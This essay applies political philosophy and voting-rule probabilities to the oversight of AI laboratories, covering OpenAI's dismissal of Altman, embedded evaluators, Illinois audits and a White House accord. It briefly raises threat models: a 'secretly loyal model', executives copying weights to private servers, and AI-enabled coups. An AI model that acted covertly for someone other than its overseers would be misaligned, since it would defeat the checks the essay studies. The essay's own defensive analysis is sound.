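### Locke on preventing tyranny

Older writers on resistance and self-defence asked for particular kinds of evidence rather than multiplying probabilities by harms. In his *Second Treatise* (1689), John Locke argued that people have a right to prevent tyranny as well as to escape it. To make them wait, he wrote, is to tell them to be slaves first and then take care of their liberty. He thought rulers hold power in trust for a purpose and forfeit it if they plainly work against that purpose. A nonprofit's directors might take a similar view of a chief executive who works against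 its mission.

Locke thought suspicion alone did not justify resistance. He expected people to put up with great mistakes and many bad laws, and to resist only after "a long train of abuses" that all pointed the same way. He compared them to passengers who notice that their captain keeps steering for Algiers, then a notorious slave market, and always returns to that course after bad weather forces him off it. The signs he listed include rulers saying one thing and doing another, and promoting or dropping officials according to whether they help with the scheme.

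A series of small incidents can be strong evidence if the reports are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that one chief executive in 100 seriously deceives the board, and that a deceiver is twice as likely as an honest one to be involved in any given suspicious incident. After one incident, the chance that a chief executive is a deceiver is about 2 per cent. After ten independent incidents, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a chance of about 91 per cent. But if the ten reports amount to only two independent pieces of evidence, the chance is about 4 per cent.

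The case against Altman was cumulative in this way. Farrow and Marantz spoke to more than 100 people and found no single decisive incident, only many small ones. Their evidence is broader than that in Ilya Sutskever's memo, which relied heavily on Mira Murati. But people who work in the same industry hear each other's stories, so 100 interviews are weaker evidence than 100 independent observations.

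Locke also limited the use of force to cases where the victim cannot safely wait for the law. A traveller may kill a highwayman who threatens him with a sword for a few pence, because no court can restore a lost life. He may not even injure someone who refuses to return £100 he was asked to hold, because a court can order repayment. At a laboratory, a misleading account of a contract is usually like the £100, since auditors can investigate later. A chief executive who was copying model weights to a private server would be closer to the highwayman.

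Locke argued that the people should judge the ruler, because those who entrust someone with power can take it back. He thought this was safe because people are slow to abandon familiar institutions and a few malcontents can't overturn a government on their own. Four directors acting in secret don't offer the same reassurance, because they can act quickly and only need a majority among themselves.

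### Imminence and Walzer's three conditions

International law has a much stricter standard for striking first. In December 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada, American sympathisers were using the steamboat *Caroline* to help a group of rebels. Canadian forces crossed into the United States at night, drove off the crew and set the boat on fire. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later insisted that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no choice of means and no time to deliberate.

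A historian cited in *The Merits of the Case*, a book chapter on the dispute, divides Webster's standard into necessity, proportionality and imminence. He thinks the raid hardly met the standard, but many other scholars think it did, so even a demanding standard leaves room to argue about the facts.

The imminence requirement would protect innocent leaders at an AI laboratory, but by the time a secretly loyal model was about to act, the directors might have no way to stop it. The necessity requirement is more useful because it means checking whether a milder measure would work.

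The American political philosopher Michael Walzer thought Webster's standard too strict. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that a state may strike first if three conditions hold:

- the enemy clearly intends to do harm;
- the enemy is making active preparations that turn the intention into a real danger;
- waiting, or doing anything other than fighting, would greatly increase the risk.

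OpenAI's directors would have failed this test, because their complaint was about Altman's honesty and they did not publicly accuse him of intending or preparing any particular harm. They had a better case for not waiting, because they would have lost their majority if Sutskever had changed his mind before they acted.

The directors may still have been right even though their case fails Walzer's test. His conditions are for wars, which kill people, while a dismissed chief executive loses a job that nobody has a right to keep. A board can reasonably act on less evidence than a state needs to start a war. The stricter conditions would be relevant if overseers considered something much more destructive, such as sabotaging a laboratory's models.

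### What OpenAI's board told the public

When OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving, it said the board had made its decision after a "deliberative review process". It said the board had found that he was "not consistently candid" with it, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. The announcement did not describe any specific incident.

The complaint was serious even without an accusation of physical danger. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Directors who can't trust their main source of information can't estimate how likely a harm is or how bad it would be, so they have reason to act on less evidence than they would otherwise need. But any board that falls out with its chief executive can claim to have lost trust in him, and outsiders can't test that claim without details.

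The directors may have kept quiet to protect Murati and Sutskever, who still worked at the company, or because they feared a lawsuit. These are good reasons to withhold a witness's name, but they don't explain why the board gave no examples. The directors could have said, without exposing a confidential source, that they had learned about ChatGPT's launch from social media.

### What the WilmerHale review found

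On 8 December 2023, a committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm read more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary of the review the following March. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

Taken with WilmerHale's other finding, that last phrase means that the directors were allowed to dismiss Altman and were also allowed to keep him. Similarly, an employer may be free to dismiss someone for repeated lateness without being obliged to. People have read too much into the phrase, including Gerut (2024), who took it in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* to mean that the board should not have fired him.

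WilmerHale also found that the directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. This supports their honesty about why they acted, but it doesn't establish that Altman had misled them. The firm criticized the directors for rushing the decision without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. That is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" in the announcement, unless the directors had deliberated at length among themselves without investigating much.

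As Gerut noted, the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. OpenAI has not published anything longer, and according to Tech Brew, the investigation never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary mentions several briefings to the committee but no report, which is consistent with this. In Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow contrasts this with the long reports that WilmerHale published on Enron and WorldCom.

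The comparison isn't exact, because Enron and WorldCom had collapsed in accounting scandals and OpenAI was still in business. Companies have a legitimate reason to prefer oral advice, since opponents in a lawsuit might obtain a written report. But without a report, nobody outside a small group can compare WilmerHale's conclusions with the evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Lawrence Summers, one of the two directors who oversaw the review, left the board in November 2025 after the release of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein. If there is no written report, OpenAI now depends partly on the other director, Bret Taylor, to remember what the firm told them.

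Elon Musk's lawsuit later made some of the evidence public. His lawyers used testimony from Murati, Sutskever and Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). Gerrit De Vynck, a Washington Post reporter, told Bennett (2026), in *Jury throws out Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, that the trial had brought a lot of transparency. But it took place two and a half years after Altman's firing, and only because a wealthy competitor had sued. Employees deciding whether to sign the staff letter in November 2023 had none of this testimony.

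### Evidence, authority and reasons others can check

Arguments about the dismissal often confuse three questions: whether the evidence was sufficient, whether the directors were entitled to act on it, and whether anyone else could verify their reasons. A good answer to one doesn't make up for a bad answer to another. For example, an officer who secretly delays a president's valid order has no authority to veto it, even if he has excellent evidence that the president is unfit.

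OpenAI's directors clearly had the authority to dismiss the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing its mission. Musk's lawyers paid him $1,500 an hour, but OpenAI's own review also found that the board had acted within its discretion.

It is less clear whether the evidence was sufficient. Musk's lawyer asked Schizer to assume that Altman had released a model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. This is sensible, because evading a safety check weakens it even if nothing goes wrong that time. But Schizer was judging assumed facts, and Sutskever had not verified the similar allegation in his memo. The directors would have had a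 much stronger case if they had checked the allegation and given Altman a chance to respond before acting.

The directors did worst on verification. Some evidence has to stay secret, but a board can show it to an outside lawyer or a retired judge, who could confirm publicly that it supports the allegations. If the board did this before a dismissal, it would also help with the main weakness of the decision rule, because someone other than the accuser would estimate the probability.

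### Inquiry, suspension and dismissal

A board can investigate a chief executive, suspend him or dismiss him, and each step has its own threshold of evidence. OpenAI's directors therefore had options between dismissing Altman and doing nothing. The table below applies the decision rule to all three steps, using invented units of harm.

| Response | Harm averted if the suspicion is right (H) | Cost if it is wrong (C) | Better than doing nothing when *p* is above | Best choice when *p* is |
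|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | 19 | 1 | 5% | 5% to 30% |
| Suspension | 40 | 10 | 20% | 30% to 60% |
| Dismissal | 60 | 40 | 40% | above 60% |

The expected gain from each response is *p* × H − (1 − *p*) × C. If the board thinks there is an even chance that the suspicion is right, dismissal gains 10 units on average, an inquiry gains 9 and a suspension gains 15. A board that compared dismissal only with doing nothing would wrongly dismiss the chief executive, even though suspension has a higher expected gain. It is more useful to compare each response with the next mildest one, which for dismissal is suspension.

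Graded responses don't solve the problem of enormous harms by themselves. If every figure for harm averted were 1,000 times larger, dismissal would become the best choice at a probability of only about 0.15 per cent. Each step therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence that high stakes can't lower:

1. To open an **inquiry**, the board should have a specific allegation from someone with direct knowledge of it.
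2. To suspend the chief executive, it should have documents or independent witnesses that support the allegation, and a reason to think that leaving him in charge is unsafe.
3. To dismiss him for misconduct, it should have written findings from an investigation in which he was able to answer the allegations.

A board would still be free to dismiss a chief executive for ordinary reasons such as poor results or bad strategy. If it needed proof of wrongdoing every time, failing leaders would be too hard to remove. The stricter standard applies when a board accuses its leader of being dangerous or dishonest, because that accusation can ruin an innocent person and throw the company into chaos.

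In an emergency, the board could skip the inquiry and suspend the chief executive at once. Under Locke's distinction, if he seemed to be copying the company's models to a private server that night, the directors could cut off his access on incomplete evidence, because they might never get the copies back. They would not need to dismiss him that night, because the suspension would already have removed his access, and he could return if he had an innocent explanation.

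The main danger of an inquiry is that it warns the chief executive. Sutskever kept his memo from Altman for this reason. A board can reduce the risk by securing the company's records before telling the chief executive anything, and by forbidding him to dismiss witnesses during the inquiry. OpenAI's board depended on one wavering director, which other boards should avoid.

A rival executive could also misuse inquiries by making one allegation after another, and a chief executive who is always under investigation will struggle to lead. The board could respond by refusing to reopen a closed inquiry without new evidence.

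A suspension might have provoked a revolt at OpenAI too, since Altman's supporters would have doubted that he would return. But fewer of them might have threatened to leave if the board had promised him a hearing.

The directors would have needed to allow enough time for an investigation. WilmerHale's took three months, but a suspension modelled on Section 4 of the 25th Amendment would allow only 25 days. A company would have to extend the suspension or limit the first inquiry to a few questions it could answer quickly, such as whether its lawyers had really approved a model's release without a safety review. OpenAI instead dismissed Altman before hiring investigators. It dismissed him on 17 November and hired them three weeks later, when he was already back in charge.

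## Who oversees the overseers?

Nobody has found an overseer who doesn't also need oversight. The best substitute is several overseers who owe their positions to different people and can stop one another. The main outside checks on AI laboratories in 2026 mostly lack this independence, because the company under review usually chooses the reviewer. A government could choose the reviewer instead, but then someone would have to oversee the head of the government.

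### Plato, Juvenal and the missing last guard

A board watches the chief executive, someone has to watch the board, and so on. This is the oversight regress. Adding levels helps only if the people at the last level behave well without supervision.

In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Hurwicz (2007) traced two opposite views of this problem to ancient writers. He had shared the prize for work on designing rules that hold up when people act selfishly. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that a guardian of the city is the last person who should get drunk, and Glaucon agrees that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard. About 500 years later, the Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that husbands set over their wives. He thought the guards were untrustworthy too.

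Glaucon's answer assumes that a city can find people of good character and put them in charge. Hurwicz partly agreed. He thought there were a few "intervenors", people with enough standing to restrain lower-level guardians and enough integrity not to abuse it, such as honest judges. An AI laboratory would struggle to recognise such people in advance, and a chief executive who chose them might prefer people who only look independent.

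Many rules work in practice, even though Juvenal's question suggests that enforcement is hopeless because, as Hurwicz put it, "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". Some rules need no guard at all. Hurwicz's examples include spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. A technical lock on a model's weights works similarly, but it restrains a chief executive only if the engineers who can change it are free to refuse.

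### Paying the monitor from the profits

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz proposed a solution for ordinary firms in 1972. When two people lift cargo onto a lorry together, nobody can easily tell how hard each is working, so both are tempted to slack. The team can hire a monitor, but the monitor may slack too. Alchian and Demsetz would let the monitor keep whatever is left after paying everyone else. Slacking then loses the monitor money, which is a reason to work hard even without a supervisor.

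This works if the monitor bears the cost of bad monitoring. At an AI laboratory, much of that cost could fall on outsiders. Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn $10 billion by releasing a model that has a 5 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the gain. But the company can't lose much more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only about $5 billion. An owner who keeps the profits would therefore expect to gain from releasing the model. Legal liability could make the company pay for more of the damage, but only up to the value of its assets.

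### Madison's rival powers

In *The Federalist 51*, Madison (1788) expected officials to be ambitious and wanted to use their ambition to restrain one another: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He was defending the proposed US Constitution, which divides power among a president, a legislature and the courts. He argued that each branch should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others. It should not control their pay either, because a judge who relied on the legislature for a salary would be independent in name only. He also thought the members of each branch needed the legal power to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so.

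He made an exception for judges. Because they need special qualifications, it may be best to choose them in whatever way secures those qualifications, even if another branch does the choosing. Permanent tenure soon frees them from any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them. AI evaluators also need rare expertise, and a long fixed term could protect their independence in the same way.

Madison thought a president with an absolute veto might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones, so he suggested giving the weaker branch an ally inside the stronger one. A laboratory could similarly guarantee an outside evaluator direct access to the independent directors, who have the votes but may lack the evaluator's technical knowledge.

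Madison's scheme assumes that the people checking each other remain rivals. But a laboratory's directors, staff and investors may all own shares in it, which would align their ambitions. Madison also distrusted self-appointed authorities, calling them "a precarious security" because a power that depends on nobody may take the wrong side. This objection can be raised against Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation, whose members choose their own successors.

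Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards or militarised police outside the army's command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état*, which discusses the work of the political scientist Erica De Bruin. This is some evidence that rival forces can check each other, but in this case they protect the ruler. A chief executive could keep a laboratory's security, safety and legal teams apart so that none of them could organise against him. Rival teams can restrain the person at the top only if that person can't appoint and dismiss them all.

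### When the guard is dangerous

An overseer strong enough to stop a dangerous leader may also be strong enough to become one. Political scientists call the military version of this problem the guardianship dilemma, in which an army that can defend a government can also overthrow it. Between 1945 and 2002, coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships.

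*The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that a serious outside threat makes an army more loyal, because a general who seizes power then has to face the enemy himself. In its model, full power is worth 1 to the general and his position under the present ruler is worth *b*. Let *q* be his chance of defeating the enemy, *s* the chance that a coup succeeds and *c* what he loses by attempting a coup. Loyalty is worth *b* × *q*, since he keeps his position only if he beats the enemy. A coup is worth *s* × *q* − *c*. He therefore rebels when *q* × (*s* − *b*) is greater than *c*.

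If the general is as competent as the ruler, his chance of winning any fight is his forces divided by the total forces on both sides. Suppose he has 4 units, the ruler's own defences have 1, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 0.1. A coup would succeed with probability 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. If the enemy has 16 units, *q* is 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.3 is 0.06, which is less than *c*, so he stays loyal. If the enemy has 1 unit, *q* is 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.3 is 0.24, which is more than *c*, so he rebels. A ruler who knew that the enemy was weak could give the general just 1 unit. A coup would then succeed half the time, which is too low for him to rebel. The ruler is in danger when she overestimates the enemy and hands over 4 units to a general who knows the enemy is weaker than she thinks.

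McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups come from uncertainty about the threat, not from its size. In their view, a ruler does better to hire capable guards and limit what they control, and they reject the idea that rulers prefer incompetent generals for safety. Of 27 senior Iraqi commanders at the end of the Iran-Iraq war, Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19. This fits their view, though evidence from one regime is only suggestive.

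The model is about protecting rulers from their guards, so it can't show how to protect anyone else from the ruler. But its point about information applies to AI. A government may depend on laboratories to tell it how close a foreign competitor is. If laboratory leaders exaggerate, the government may give them more power and less supervision than the danger justifies.

Guards can also betray by doing nothing. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can defect by failing to put down a rebellion as well as by staging a coup. An auditor who notices a problem and keeps quiet fails in much the same way.

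### A chain and a circle

Suppose each overseer has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to approve a dangerous act such as secretly removing a model's safeguards. Priya answers to Tom, Tom answers to Lucia, and Lucia answers to nobody. If Lucia is corrupt, she can overrule or replace the other two, so the risk is at least 10 per cent. If Omar is placed above Lucia, the risk depends on him instead. Even with 100 levels, the person at the top still has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt.

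Corruption can also spread up a chain of supervisors. Hurwicz described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Judicial officials caught the culprits in a sting operation. The officials were not elected, but the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame. Adding more supervisors of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have shared the bribes too.

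Hurwicz also described a circle of guards in which one watches the treasure, a second watches the first, a third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. He said this works if watching people makes them honest, which is a large assumption. A stricter version requires all three to agree before anyone can do something dangerous.

If Priya, Tom and Lucia must all agree, and each is independently corrupt with probability 0.1, the risk that all three are corrupt is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. Now suppose one person appointed all three, and there is a 5 per cent chance that this person has captured them. The risk becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 0.051, which is roughly 50 times as high.

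Requiring all three to agree also makes it easier to block a proper action. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of blocking such an action, the chance that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent. The table compares this arrangement with two others, using the same invented probabilities.

| Rule | Dangerous act approved, if members are independent | Dangerous act approved, with a 5% chance of capture | Proper act wrongly blocked |
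|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 5.1% | 27% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| All ten must agree | Almost 0% | 5.0% | 65% |

When one person appoints every member of an oversight body, expanding it from three members to ten hardly reduces the risk and more than doubles the chance that it blocks a proper act. Having different people appoint the members helps far more than adding members.

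The right voting rule depends on whether a wrongful approval or a wrongful refusal would be worse. Two votes out of three would suit decisions that come up often and are easy to reverse. Unanimity would suit rare acts that nobody can undo, such as copying a model's weights outside the company. Any one member should be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model, because the main risk in that case is a wrongful refusal.

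### Embedded evaluators

We can apply Madison's tests to any outside check on a laboratory by asking who appoints the checker, who pays them, and who can dismiss them.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could learn about models that it uses only internally, and would be harder to mislead than people who test a finished product from outside.

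These promises are voluntary, so each company chooses its evaluators and can end their access unless it signs that right over to someone else. Evaluators who work alongside the staff every day could also become sympathetic to them, even if nobody intends it. Besides putting the independent directors in charge of the contract, a company could give evaluators a fixed term and guarantee that dismissed evaluators may tell a public authority why they were dismissed.

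### The Illinois audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large developers, whichever is later. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

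The developer hires its own auditor. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the company must "retain" an independent third party with demonstrated technical expertise. A client normally pays its auditor and can hire a different one the following year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This should stop an auditor from owning shares in the laboratory, but an auditor who wants to keep a valuable client still has a reason to be lenient.

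Lawyers also describe what the audit covers differently. Skadden says the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act and has sound internal controls for doing so. Crowell & Moring refers to audits of "model risks and mitigations". The difference matters because each developer writes its own safety framework, so a company could comply fully with a weak one. The framework must at least cover internal governance and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

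The law also lets people other than the auditor notice trouble. The developer must publish a high-level summary of each audit report within 30 days. Like California's SB 53, the law requires an anonymous internal channel for employees' concerns, and the developer must give those who use it monthly updates. Covered employees can also use the state attorney general's hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. An engineer who saw managers mislead the auditor could therefore tell an official whom the chief executive can't dismiss. This makes the Illinois law the closest of the three checks to a circle, although the auditor is its weakest part.

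### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 agreed to four layers of control. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists them as technical controls on the models, an internal team to check those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

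These overseers mostly form a chain inside the company. Each company picks its own auditor, and the committee is only as independent as the board it comes from. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, whose parent company, SpaceX, has a board he can elect with his own votes. The accord may add more oversight at a company whose chief executive doesn't choose the directors.

These layers have no official auditor or common testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the companies under review will also help decide what counts as passing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can enforce the accord in court, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his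 ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Its defenders can point out that companies could start at once, whereas the Illinois audits are more than a year away. The text also allows for its measures to become law later. A voluntary system could show lawmakers which audits are practical, if the companies publish enough for outsiders to judge that.

| Check | Who appoints the checker? | Who pays? | Who can dismiss the checker? | Is it compulsory? |
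|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The company, unless it gives up the choice | The company or the evaluator's own funders | The company, by ending access | No |
| Illinois audit | The company | Normally the company | Normally the company, though it must then hire another auditor | Yes, from 2028 |
| White House accord: auditor | The company | Normally the company | The company | No |
| White House accord: board committee | The board | The company | Whoever controls the board | No |

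A public body could appoint the auditors instead, pay them from a levy on all the laboratories and give them fixed terms. A laboratory could still object to an auditor with ties to a competitor. Under this arrangement, the auditors would have little reason to please a laboratory's chief executive, but they might want to please the head of the public body.

### The state as final overseer

Governments can compel people to testify, close a company and send its leaders to prison, which no auditor can do. In a democracy, voters can remove the people who hold these powers. Hurwicz regarded voters as top-level guardians. If inspectors are corrupt, supervisors who hold elected office have a reason to end the corruption before the next election. The inspectors in turn watch the public, so the arrangement forms a circle and needs no infinite series of guards.

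AI companies say they accept some government involvement. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all described Trump's June 2026 order on AI as an important step. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". Such support is easy for a company to give until a government stops it from doing something profitable.

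One objection to government oversight is that the head of the government may be the next person to fear. The US president can already order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and Forethought lists heads of state beside laboratory leaders among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Inspectors need deep access to a laboratory's models, and a president who controls the inspectors might misuse that access. He could also have them go easy on a friendly company and harass its rivals.

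At the signing of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person committee to oversee AI safety. He didn't name any members or explain how it would work. If a president could appoint and dismiss all ten, the committee's size would offer almost no protection against that president, as in the last row of the table of voting rules.

Madison's reply was to divide the state as well. He wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. The United States splits power between the federal government and the states, and then among the branches of each, which Madison called "a double security". Illinois voters, for example, elect their attorney general, whom the president can't fire. If federal inspectors ignored a laboratory's breaches, state officials could still act on what an employee told them.

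Dividing authority has drawbacks for companies, which may face many different sets of rules. Illinois lawmakers modelled SB 315 on California's and New York's laws, and industry lobbyists had urged them to help create a "de facto" national standard, CNHI reported. Consistent rules are cheaper to follow, and a company shouldn't have to satisfy 50 contradictory sets of them. But states that copy each other's laws also copy the mistakes in them. Illinois requires audits only because it went further than the laws it copied.

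Elections are a slow check on AI, which is developing quickly. The most important facts about an internal model would probably be secret, so voters couldn't respond to them. Hurwicz also assumed free voting, which a leader who had used AI to seize power might abolish. The prospect of losing an election can discourage ordinary abuses of office, but it is less likely to deter someone who doesn't expect to face another election.

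Oversight is hardest when a president and a laboratory chief help each other. The president might ignore safety breaches in return for private access to the best models, and neither would then be a check on the other. State officials, judges and the opposition in Congress might still object. So might rival laboratories, which have the expertise to spot a problem and a commercial reason to publicise it. Because that commercial interest could also bias their accusations, someone independent would need to check them.

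Such a bargain would be less attractive if the state could do less with its access. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, the ruler keeps a capable general loyal by restricting his forces. Similarly, a law could let a public agency inspect models and halt their training, but not run them or direct the laboratory's research. The agency could still abuse its power by halting a safe project, but the laboratory could ask a court to lift the order. Inspectors who can read a model's weights could also copy them, so the two-person rule would have to apply to the inspectors too.
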